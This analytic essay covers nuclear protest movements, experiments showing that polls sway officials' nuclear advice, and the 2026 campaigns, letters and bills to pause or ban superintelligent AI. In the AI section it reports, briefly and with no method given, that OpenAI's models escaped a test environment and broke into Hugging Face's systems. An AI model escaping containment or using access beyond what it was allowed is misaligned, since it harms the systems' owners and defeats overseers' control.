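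Kronauer (2026), in *Young people across Europe stand up to war and militarism*, reports a larger demonstration in Germany, where 35,000 people protested in early October against "the arms race, conscription, and war". That is about a seventh of the lowest estimate for the 1981 Bonn rally, and nuclear weapons were only part of the complaint. Conscription gives young people a more immediate reason to march than nuclear weapons do.

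### Why there is no mass movement

Low salience is the most obvious explanation. Meyer points out that, unlike other environmental threats, nuclear weapons are physically distant from most people's lives and could do their damage without warning. Melissa Parke, ICAN's director, thinks many people have become resigned to them as "a permanent fixture in our world", according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025). But few people were thinking about nuclear weapons in 1953 or 1978 either, so low salience describes the present quiet but does not explain why the events of 2026 did not end it.

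A better explanation for the weak pressure is that protesters have no single decision to oppose. NATO's 1979 plan named the missiles, the countries and the year, so protesters had a deadline and a parliament to lobby. New START expired without any legislature having to vote on it. Modernisation mostly replaces old submarines, missiles and warheads over many years, often at existing bases, so few residents find construction starting near their homes, as people in Lynnfield did.

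The lack of a clear target for protest explains weak public pressure better in the United States than in Britain. The British government has raised the limit on its warhead stockpile and is spending £15 billion on a new warhead, according to CND's *No nuclear war. Protest at Britain's nuclear bomb factory*. These are definite decisions, and Aldermaston is an obvious place to protest against them. CND has called a demonstration there for March 2027. If few people attend, the lack of a target will seem a weaker explanation.

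Fear of Russia matters in Germany, where both the foreign ministry's reasoning and the ARD poll point to the war in Ukraine. But many West Germans also feared the Soviet Union in 1981, and they still marched. One difference may be that they also feared NATO's planned missiles. Pressing their own government made sense if their alliance might start a nuclear war or fight one on their soil. A march in Berlin is less likely to reduce the danger when the threats come mainly from Moscow.

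Other causes also compete for activists' time. In March 2026, organisers counted 500,000 people at a London march against the far right, while police counted about 50,000 (junge Welt's *UK*). That October the city held its 37th national march for Palestine, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *At London march against Gaza genocide, leaders offer Labour's token sanctions* (2026). People in Britain are clearly willing to demonstrate, but CND has to persuade them that its cause is as urgent. Competition probably makes a weak movement weaker, but it is hard to see it as the original cause of the weakness. Activists left the test-ban campaign to oppose the Vietnam War after the 1963 treaty had already removed the fallout that had mobilised many of them.

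Meyer's theory suggests that a lack of dissent among experts is part of the explanation. Government scientists disagreed about testing in the 1950s, and former presidential advisers testified against missile defence in 1969. There is little sign of similar dissent over the end of New START, so campaigners have fewer insiders to make their case respectable. ICAN's strategy may also have contributed, since lobbying diplomats from Austria or South Africa doesn't require large protests in London. British and American voters can ask their governments to join the ban treaty, but no government in either country has come close to doing so.

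A return to explosive testing would be the easiest of the dangers now under discussion to build a mass campaign against. It would have a date, a place and a government to blame, and people living near the test site would have reason to worry about leaks. But the tests would probably take place underground, which would spare most people the fallout that caused so much alarm before 1963.

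## Experiments that tell officials what the public wants

In all the nuclear cases since 1954, officials were hearing from the public, generals, scientists and foreign governments at the same time. In April 1958, for example, Dulles had to consider allied opinion, scientific advice and the Soviet halt to testing. Historians can't observe what would have happened if the public had been indifferent, so they have to work out from documents how much each reason counted.

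An experiment avoids this problem by using an invented crisis. Researchers give all the officials the same description of it, then randomly assign each one to read a poll showing that the public either supports or opposes an attack. With enough officials, the two groups will be much alike in party, age and general attitude to force. If one group recommends an attack more often, the poll is the likely reason. Such information about public opinion is called a public cue, the counterpart of an elite cue.

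### Three nuclear crises

Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, describe their study as the first experimental evidence that public opinion affects officials' views on using nuclear weapons. Between October 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed 103 British parliamentarians, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones. The parliamentarians answered through a poll of members run by the company Survation. The researchers recruited the employees, who had policy roles, through the online survey platform Prolific. Participants imagined being the national security adviser to the president or the prime minister and read three secret memos about fictional crises.

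In the first crisis, the president or prime minister had publicly promised a "devastating nuclear response" if Iran used chemical weapons. Iran then attacked American or British bases in the Middle East with missiles and nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. Military leaders offered two ways to strike back at key Iranian military sites. A few nuclear missiles would have a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons but would cause significant collateral damage. Using many conventional missiles would cause less collateral damage but have only a moderate chance of success. According to the memo, the government was divided.

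Some participants then read that polls taken before the attack had found 81 per cent of citizens in favour of nuclear retaliation for the use of chemical weapons, while others read that 81 per cent were opposed. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to advise a nuclear strike, and how likely they thought their leader was to prefer one. The table shows the share in each group who chose an answer on the "likely" side, first with the public opposed and then with the public in favour. The last column is about a later memo on India and Pakistan.

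| Group | Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Expected their own leader to prefer one | Expected India's leader to prefer nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% → 57% | 48% → 67% | 61% → 82% |
| British government employees | 26% → 42% | 37% → 59% | 58% → 83% |
| British parliamentarians | 19% → 35% | 23% → 36% | 64% → 77% |

For both groups of government employees, the p-value for their advice on Iran was below 0.001, meaning that if the poll had no effect, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such surveys. For the parliamentarians it was 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The authors attribute this to the small sample, which is reasonable because the gap of 16 percentage points was the same as among the British employees. But if the 103 parliamentarians were split about evenly between the two conditions,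 the gap was roughly 18 people against 10, so a few different answers would have changed it considerably.

The change in the parliamentarians' expectations of the prime minister was far from significant (p = 0.377), although the share expecting nuclear use rose by 13 points. The tests used all seven points of the scale and adjusted for gender, age and party, so their results can differ from the simple percentages. The article's introduction says that participants across the samples were significantly more willing to support nuclear use and more likely to expect it, which is too strong a claim for the parliamentarians.

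About a third of the government employees read no poll. Their answers generally fell between those of the other two groups, which suggests that public support made employees more willing to advise a nuclear strike and public opposition made them less willing. But even after reading that 81 per cent of the public opposed a nuclear strike, about a third of the American employees would have advised one when a conventional attack was available.

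In the second crisis, North Korea fired nuclear missiles at an American or British carrier group and at the South Korean port of Busan, killing more than 42,000 people. The choice was again between nuclear and conventional retaliation, and the polls showed 83 per cent for or against. A favourable poll raised the share advising a nuclear strike by only 9 to 11 points. The effect was significant among British government employees (p = 0.002) but not among American employees or parliamentarians. (The article's results section misprints the significant group as "U. government employees", but its introduction and discussion both identify the British group. So does Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), a summary from the centre where three of the authors work.)

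Smetana and colleagues suggest that public opinion matters less once somebody has broken the nuclear taboo. This is plausible, and support for a nuclear strike was higher in this scenario than in the Iranian one. But the researchers randomized only which poll participants read, and the two crises differed in other ways. For example, North Korea still had nuclear weapons, and an adviser might think that destroying them quickly was more important than any poll. The experiment therefore can't show that the broken taboo caused the weaker effect.

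In the third crisis, Pakistan had dropped four small nuclear bombs on Indian barracks in Kashmir, and participants judged how likely India's prime minister was to prefer nuclear retaliation. The poll, this time of Indian citizens, had a significant effect in all three groups. Dulles and Haig reasoned similarly about real allies when they told presidents what German or British voters would make their governments do. But India is a democracy, and the authors caution that officials might give less weight to public opinion in China, Russia or North Korea.

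The authors also say that many participants thought foreign leaders were easier to influence than their own. The averages suggest this, but each participant saw only one version of each poll, so the results don't show how any one person would have reacted to the other version. The Indian crisis also differed from the other two.

### Earlier experiments on military force

Three earlier experiments found effects of similar size for conventional military action. The first was by Tomz and colleagues, who tested both responsiveness and selection. To test responsiveness, they surveyed in 2015 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

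The questionnaire in *Supplementary Information For "Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies"* describes a scenario in which ten armed terrorists come out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border to take hostages. Some escape back into Lebanon, and the security establishment disagrees about whether to attack their bases there. Members read either that more than 75 per cent of voters wanted an attack or that more than 75 per cent opposed one. They also read that citizens on that side were demonstrating and writing to their representatives. According to Smetana and colleagues, support for an attack was 16 points higher among members who read that the public favoured it.

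Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the effect of a protest movement. But the poll, the demonstrations and the letters all changed together, so it can't show whether the demonstrations added anything to the poll's effect. The study was also fairly small, with 87 replies from the 288 people the researchers contacted. About three-quarters of those who replied were former Knesset members, and left-wing parties had a larger share of the sample than of the Knesset over those years. But 43 per cent of those who replied had been ministers or deputy ministers, so many of them knew from experience how governments make such decisions.

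Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia asked British parliamentarians about military patrols in the South China Sea. Support rose by 19 points when they learned that the public was in favour. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, asked whether public opinion also sways unelected officials. American military officers were 15 points more likely to support an operation in Somalia when the public supported it than when it was opposed. Anton Peez and Felix Bethke found that public opinion affected American foreign policy practitioners' views on sanctions against Russia.

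Fear of losing elections may explain only part of these results. Members of the Knesset did expect that defying the public would do a government serious political damage. But military officers and government employees don't stand for election, and in the Iranian crisis the poll affected British employees as much as British parliamentarians. (The parliamentarians were answering as an imaginary adviser, which may have made them think less about keeping their seats.) Some officials may simply believe that a democratic government should do what the public wants. Smetana and colleagues point out that their experiment can't distinguish this belief from political self-interest, because both lead to the same answer.

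They also describe a second way for opinion to matter, in which a poll changes what an official does without changing the official's mind. An official who is sure that a nuclear strike would be wrong may still expect a poll favouring one to sway colleagues, and so start building a coalition against the strike early.

To test whether security policy affects whom voters select, Tomz and colleagues asked citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between invented parties or candidates. The Israeli survey described each party by seven randomly assigned features, including its economic policy, its security policy (from "definitely dovish" to "definitely hawkish"), and its leader's gender and military experience. In both countries, security policy influenced people's choices about as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

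This is good evidence that voters care about security policy when they know where the parties stand. However, the Israeli survey asked people to say which features the two parties shared before choosing between them, which made differences hard to miss. Voters can miss them more easily in real elections, because the candidates may sound alike, as they did on Vietnam in 1968, and voters are often thinking about something else.

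### The nuclear taboo and support for nuclear use

In all the experiments on military action, officials were more willing to use force when they heard that the public wanted it. This complicates the usual account of the nuclear taboo, in which public opinion holds leaders back. Nina Tannenwald, the scholar most closely associated with the idea, studied American decisions after 1945. As Smetana and colleagues summarise her work, leaders were acutely aware of public opposition to nuclear weapons that developed after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She considers this opposition one of the main reasons they did not use the bomb against North Korea, China or North Vietnam. T. V. Paul, who prefers to call this restraint a tradition, puts more weight on leaders' fear for their reputations, but that fear also comes partly from expecting public disapproval.

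A survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017 made public opinion look much less reliable as a restraint on the use of nuclear weapons. They asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear attack on a densely populated city would avoid a ground invasion expected to kill many American soldiers. More than half preferred the nuclear attack, and almost 60 per cent would have approved of a decision to carry it out.

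Later studies found that support for nuclear strikes depends heavily on what people have just read. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery used the Iranian scenario but reminded people of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians, and support for bombing the city fell. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of what happens after a nuclear explosion reduced support. Lauren Sukin found that Americans and South Koreans were less supportive when the enemy signalled nuclear restraint.

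Public support for using nuclear weapons also varies with the country surveyed and the enemy. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found low support for nuclear strikes on North Korea among Americans, Japanese and South Koreans, even in retaliation. Janina Dill, working with Sagan and Valentino, found less support for nuclear use in Britain than in the United States, France or Israel. According to Peace Research Center Prague, Russians' approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO did not change significantly after the invasion of Ukraine, although members of the Russian elite had called for strikes.

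The same people can also want contradictory things. Herzog (2026), in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, notes that some studies find the public in Western democracies willing to support nuclear strikes, while others find that the same public wants to abolish nuclear weapons. A president could therefore truthfully cite one study in favour of a strike and another in favour of disarmament, and which one an adviser hears about might depend on who writes the briefing.

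Officials tend to be more cautious than the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, compared American military officers and strategists with two samples of the American public, one surveyed before the war in Ukraine and one after it began. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to support nuclear use. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or who thought the issue more important, gave answers closer to those of the officers and strategists.

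That is encouraging for disarmament campaigners, who try to get people to know more about nuclear weapons and pay more attention to them. But people who already follow the subject may differ from everyone else in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that informing or alarming the rest would change their minds. Logan suggests that avoiding nuclear war may depend on officials' restraint, because public support for using the weapons is so high and so easily changed. The experiment by Smetana and colleagues makes that restraint seem less reliable, because officials in it became less restrained when they thought the public wanted a strike.

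"Atomic Responsiveness" also led to an argument with ICAN, the campaign behind the nuclear ban treaty. Florian Eblenkamp, ICAN's advocacy coordinator, debated the article on social media. Peace Research Center Prague then published his critique and a reply by Herzog, who co-wrote the article, in a series of policy briefs. In the reply, *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading* (2026), Herzog discusses research design and what democratic debate means for nuclear restraint, and argues for keeping analysis separate from advocacy.

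The original article ends by advising governments to be proactive about their citizens' nuclear preferences. It says that efforts such as NATO's campaign to "raise the nuclear IQ" could bring significant benefits if they succeed in informing public opinion. The Indian scenario supports part of this advice, since participants took a nuclear threat more seriously when the public supported it. But the experiment did not test whether such a campaign would change public opinion, or whether more credible threats would make anyone safer. ICAN could instead conclude from the same data that making the public more hostile to nuclear weapons would make advisers less likely to recommend them.

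### From a survey to a real decision

In these experiments, telling officials about a poll changed what many of them said they would advise. That makes it hard to believe, as many scholars did after the Second World War, that officials ignore the public on security. It also makes the historical evidence from 1958 and 1981 more believable, because it shows that officials can react to public opinion when everything else stays the same. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how strongly officials react in practice.

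The experiments may well exaggerate the effect. A memo of a few hundred words has room for only a few facts, so the poll is bound to stand out. A real adviser would also have intelligence reports, calls from allies and the opinions of colleagues to consider. Participants also had no reason to doubt the poll, whereas Kull and Destler found that many members of Congress distrust polls.

The fictional polls were also unusually one-sided. All three had majorities in the top band of Thomas Graham's study of arms control, so the experiments don't show what officials would do if the public were split 55 to 45. A British poll with 81 per cent in favour of a nuclear strike is especially hard to imagine, since fewer than half of adults in the British Pugwash poll supported having nuclear weapons at all.

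Smetana and colleagues chose crises in which the leader had already made a public nuclear threat, because public opinion should matter more than usual in those cases. Leaders who back down from such threats may lose support at home. The researchers expect public opinion to matter much less when leaders have threatened less openly.

The experiments might also understate the effect of real public pressure. Participants risked nothing by ignoring the poll, while a politician who ignores voters may lose office. Most of the studies also did not include an organised movement. A sentence about a poll is easier to ignore than the weekly letters Senator Percy received about missile defence. A movement can also make an issue seem more important than a poll would, even with the support of only a minority.

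Advisers may also respond to public opinion differently from heads of government. In Powlick's study of the withdrawal from Lebanon, public opinion influenced mid-level officials much more than it influenced Reagan. The government employees and military officers in the experiments were more like those officials than like Reagan, and most of the employees were probably further from power than Powlick's interviewees. Participants expected their leaders to respond to the polls on Iran, but this was only a guess.

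The experiments also involved different decisions from the ones campaigners tried to influence. Officials chose whether to launch an attack, send forces or impose sanctions. Campaigners against nuclear tests, missile defence and the Euromissiles wanted governments to stop testing or deploying weapons. Governments make those decisions over months or years, with budgets and negotiations to consider, and opponents have time to respond. None of the experiments tested whether officials would accept a moratorium or a treaty because the public wanted one.

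No comparable experiment on AI policy appears to have been published, though one would not be hard to design. Officials could read the same proposal to license or pause frontier AI development, with the reported poll result varied at random to include both small and large majorities. Researchers could also tell only some of the officials about an organised campaign, to separate its effect from that of the poll. Without such an experiment, applying a 16-point effect from a fictional missile crisis to AI would be a guess. An adviser in that crisis has to recommend something quickly, whereas an official who learns that the public wants stricter rules on AI can often put off the decision.

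## Campaigns to slow or halt advanced AI, and the dispute over building a mass movement

Since 2023, several campaigns have tried to make it harder for governments to put off decisions about advanced AI. Most are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people in nearly every field and might be impossible to control. PauseAI wants a pause in frontier AI development, ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked only for a way to slow development later. People who share these worries disagree about whether a mass movement would help or do damage.

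### Marches and hunger strikes

PauseAI began in 2023 and forbids its members to break the law. Its protests were tiny at first. Holly Elmore, who ran its American branch, said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Funding was also scarce. In a comment under Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Elmore wrote that one grant-maker and some individual donors were paying her to campaign full-time, and that she knew of no other money for public advocacy from effective altruism, the philanthropic network that funds much AI safety research.

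In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike in Britain, India and the San Francisco Bay Area. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London because he thought a one-day protest put no real pressure on a company.

The marches of 2026 were larger. In February about 300 people walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* calls it the biggest AI protest Britain had seen. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. In July about 350 people marched in San Francisco. *San Francisco*, on the party-aligned German site RF-News, calls that march the largest such demonstration in American history. On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI in San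 Francisco, according to an AFP report on the Greek site Zougla. Trazzi, who organised the protest, was now asking Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence when they met in Shenzhen the following week. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds more marched in London that month.

The largest of these crowds was much smaller than the roughly 2,000 people who marched in London against military spending that autumn. The marches also did not grow much after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trazzi's group had announced rallies in about 20 cities for November, so the San Francisco figure alone understates the turnout. There is no clear sign that any march changed what a company or a government did.

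### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but the companies carried on, as The Guardian (2023) reported that September. Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, said he hadn't expected the letter to stop them.

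Another statement that year warned of extinction but called for no restrictions, and company leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed this one. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares the two. In October 2025 the institute went further than in 2023 and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it was safe and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. A briefing for citizen lobbyists, *cheat sheet*, puts the number of signatories at more than 136,000.

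The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast AI systems take over AI research. The signatories fear that AI systems will soon do much of the work of designing their successors, faster than people can follow. No company wants to slow down alone and lose ground to its rivals, so the signatories want a neutral way to check that every company has slowed down.

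On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed by name. The count soon passed 1,200, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

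These signatures carry unusual weight because many signatories stand to lose money if AI development slows. But the letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". A company could endorse the letter and keep training at full speed, which probably explains some of the letter's success. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, complains in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the danger of reaching it.

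### ControlAI's lobbying

ControlAI, which is based in Britain, works mainly by briefing legislators in private. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) states that the group had briefed 279 legislators and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. More than 110 British lawmakers had joined its campaign to treat superintelligence as a national security threat. Miotti also credits the group with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. The debates and hearings did take place, but the claims about the group's influence are its own.

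The group also tries to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one video that it paid a popular creator to make drew 1.6 million. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that these brought in between 5 and 10 parliamentary supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The private briefings clearly won over most of the group's supporters in parliament.

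ControlAI wrote the bill that Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The bill would ban any AI system that could seriously damage British security by bypassing or disabling the human authorities, and restrict the "precursors" to such systems, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support such legislation.

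The group also advised on an American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause development of advanced systems until the department had staff and safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House and Senate versions were in committee in November.

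Neither bill looked likely to pass when Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!* reported on them in September. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which means the government did not propose it. Still, getting bills introduced in two countries within three weeks is the most concrete result any of these campaigns has achieved. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face breach helped a great deal, and ControlAI had a text ready when politicians became interested.

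The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments will accept more economic cost once they see AI as a security problem. That may be right, and ControlAI is counting on it. But outsiders have less say over security than over most domestic policy, so a campaign that persuades governments to treat AI as a security problem might then find it harder to influence their AI policy.

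### What the polls measured

The best detailed polling on these questions dates from 2025, before the Hugging Face breach, and its results depend heavily on what pollsters ask. The Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and compares them with other polls.

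| What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Losing control of AI (various polls) | Around 60% concerned |
| AI's effect on relationships | 60% concerned |
| AI's effect on jobs | 57% concerned |
| Whether AI will benefit humanity | 31% confident that it will |
| Whether AI developers have the public's interests and safety in mind | 33% said yes, 42% said no |
| How AI ranks among important problems | Below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment |

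The last row is about salience. Someone can tell a pollster they worry about losing control of AI but vote based on the cost of living. Better-off people were more optimistic about AI, and women were more concerned than men.

Support for regulation in general looks very high. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey of the British public, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. The lobbyists' briefing tells people to quote a 2025 Gallup figure that 97 per cent of Americans agree AI needs rules. Almost anyone can agree with that, including the head of an AI company who would oppose a pause. PauseAI's American organising director, Felix de Simone, says a pause is "broadly popular" with the public, but agreeing that AI needs rules is a much weaker position than accepting criminal penalties for training a model. The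 freeze campaign had the same difficulty in 1982, when a large majority supported its demand but the issue decided few votes.

### The case for a mass movement

Supporters of a mass movement point first to the record of quiet advocacy. Safety advocates inside government and the companies helped bring about Joe Biden's executive order on AI in 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Trump then revoked the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. When insiders win a policy that few voters notice, a new government can drop it with little public opposition.

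The other main argument for a mass movement is that it could counter the industry's money. In August 2025 a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give money to candidates, launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Supporters of a mass movement argue that a few experts in Washington can't match that, but many angry voters might. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

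Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, also thinks that technical people underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. She points to the climate movement, where groups with very different tactics agree on one overall goal. Critics of AI have no such shared goal yet. Hollywood writers, people living near data centres and researchers who fear extinction all have complaints about AI, but they want different things done about it.

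### Leicht's objections and the events of 2026

The policy writer Anton Leicht made the fullest case against a movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. He first argued that choosing a demand is hard because a movement needs a simple goal that stays the same for years, while the right policy for AI keeps changing with the technology. If campaigners had united behind a limit on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, he wrote, that demand would already be unworkable. A year later the Sanders bill used the same number to decide which systems its pause would cover, although it lets the new department change the threshold every year.

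Leicht also wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as Britain's exit from the European Union, which united campaigners with many different reasons. The demand to ban superintelligence now comes close to being such a goal, since it is short and doesn't depend on this year's models. But definitions of superintelligence differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which on a literal reading might cover some models already on sale. Sobel's bill would cover only systems able to defeat the authorities. People who march for the same ban could easily be disappointed by one of these laws or alarmed by the other.

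He also worries about losing control of the message. He thinks arguments about extinction are too complicated to draw large crowds, so organisers would have to recruit people who care about jobs, inequality or the environment, and those people might take over the movement. There are some signs of this. Many of the marchers in San Francisco in July talked about layoffs at technology companies, and one protester in London wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. PauseAI accepts this risk and welcomes anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason.

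Leicht's strongest evidence is a 2025 vote in which 99 senators rejected a plan to stop states from making their own AI laws. He thinks public opposition to the plan succeeded because senators believed it was genuine, and that they would have dismissed the same phone calls if a donor-funded group had organised them. But the vote also supports his opponents' case, since it shows that public anger can defeat the industry in Congress. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can organise that anger without making it seem less genuine.

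In September 2026 the conservative website RedState made the kind of attack Leicht had predicted. *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeated a claim that ControlAI had drafted Sanders's bill in London with money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The article overstates ControlAI's role, because the *Time* passage it quotes says ControlAI wrote the British bill and only "consulted" on the American one. But Tallinn does support ControlAI. The attack supports Leicht's point about funding, but it doesn't show that avoiding a mass movement would have helped. ControlAI's influence came mostly from meetings with legislators, and opponents could still describe it as a rich man's project. A group with a million small donors would be less open to that charge.

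Leicht also feared that the public would judge every safety group by its most extreme supporters. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Rogers thinks a radical wing can help moderates by drawing attention to their cause, as the road-blocking group Insulate Britain did for home insulation, but that violence can discredit everyone. Leicht accepts the research behind this but replies that moderates benefit only when people can tell them apart from the radicals; few voters could name two AI safety groups, let alone distinguish them.

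AI became a more partisan issue in American politics in 2026, but not a completely partisan one. A left-wing independent and Democrats sponsored the superintelligence ban, and after the November elections the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked her party to put it at the top of its agenda. Yet members of both parties sponsored a bill in July that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and Vice President J. D. Vance told companies that were "building Frankenstein" to stop. It is hard to blame the partisanship on a mass movement, because the few hundred people who marched in San Francisco were too few to count as one.

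For the same reason, the events of 2026 haven't settled the dispute. Politicians and company leaders paid more attention to AI risk after a frightening incident, a letter from insiders and some well-prepared lobbying. That favours Leicht's view that experts can get attention without a mass movement. But they got little more than attention, and his opponents always said the test would come when a government had to defy the industry.

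### Extinction or jobs

Campaigners also disagree about what to tell people. ControlAI talks about extinction to all audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is a mistake for the general public. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message as equally compelling.

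Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came third, with modest results. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The paper's summary says existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

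The paper attributes the result to people's tendency to avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. Internet searches show a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even as the famous letters came out, and those for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

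The test measured which message people preferred, though, not whether they then signed a petition. A message that ranks last of six can still persuade a small group to volunteer their weekends, which is how most of today's activists joined. Jobs may also be a weaker theme than the scores suggest. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about employment but saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected it to politics. The fieldwork took place nine months before the Hugging Face breach, which gave people a real example of AI systems out of control.

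*The Day After* found a huge audience in 1983, which seems at first to contradict the paper. The paper argues that mass destruction wasn't abstract to those viewers, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. The campaign against nuclear tests is better evidence for the paper's view, because it spread through worries about a nearby harm, strontium-90 in milk and children's teeth.

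But the same campaign shows the danger of relying on a nearby harm. After the 1963 treaty removed most of the fallout, many people who had worried about milk lost interest. Similarly, a government could respond to a campaign about children by restricting chatbots for teenagers, and to one about jobs by paying for retraining. Both might be good policies, but neither would stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the campaigners would then have to persuade a satisfied public to keep going. Leicht's warning about winning the wrong policies applies especially to such campaigns.

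### The argument from precedent

Activists often cite nuclear protest as proof that citizens can restrain a strategic technology. In 2023, Harrison studied protests against technologies including nuclear weapons, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of particular outcomes. His estimate was 20 to 40 percentage points for "Reagan's move towards a 'nuclear freeze'" and 5 to 15 points for the treaties that followed. An increase of 30 points would mean, for example, that Reagan had a 70 per cent chance of changing course with the protests and a 40 per cent chance without them.

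Harrison acknowledges that these figures are his own judgement after two to four hours of reading on each case, and that he has taken part in AI protests. In his original definition, he assumed that the outcome was certain once the protests had happened. He changed the definition after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that this would exaggerate the protests' influence.

The Reagan estimate is also flawed, because Reagan opposed a freeze throughout and never moved towards one. He told the protesters "I'm with you" in April 1982 and made his accusations about foreign agents that autumn. Harrison reverses the order, writing that Reagan began by calling them dupes of Moscow. The campaign probably influenced his language and the timing of arms talks, but nobody has a sound way to express that influence as a percentage.

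The choice of cases is a more general weakness. Harrison looked for technologies that somebody had restrained and where protest might have helped. Those cases can show that success is possible, but they are little help in estimating how often protest succeeds, because the failures are missing.

Critics also doubt that AI resembles these cases. Mikhail Samin objected that none of the earlier protesters faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments saw as so important to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that actual spending on AI lobbying was comparable to what biotechnology firms had spent, and that Germany's 2010 extension of nuclear plants' lifetimes, which the government later reversed, had been worth about €73 billion to energy companies. His reply on money was reasonable in 2023 but is much less convincing now, since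 political groups concerned with AI had raised more than $200 million for the 2026 elections alone, according to an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

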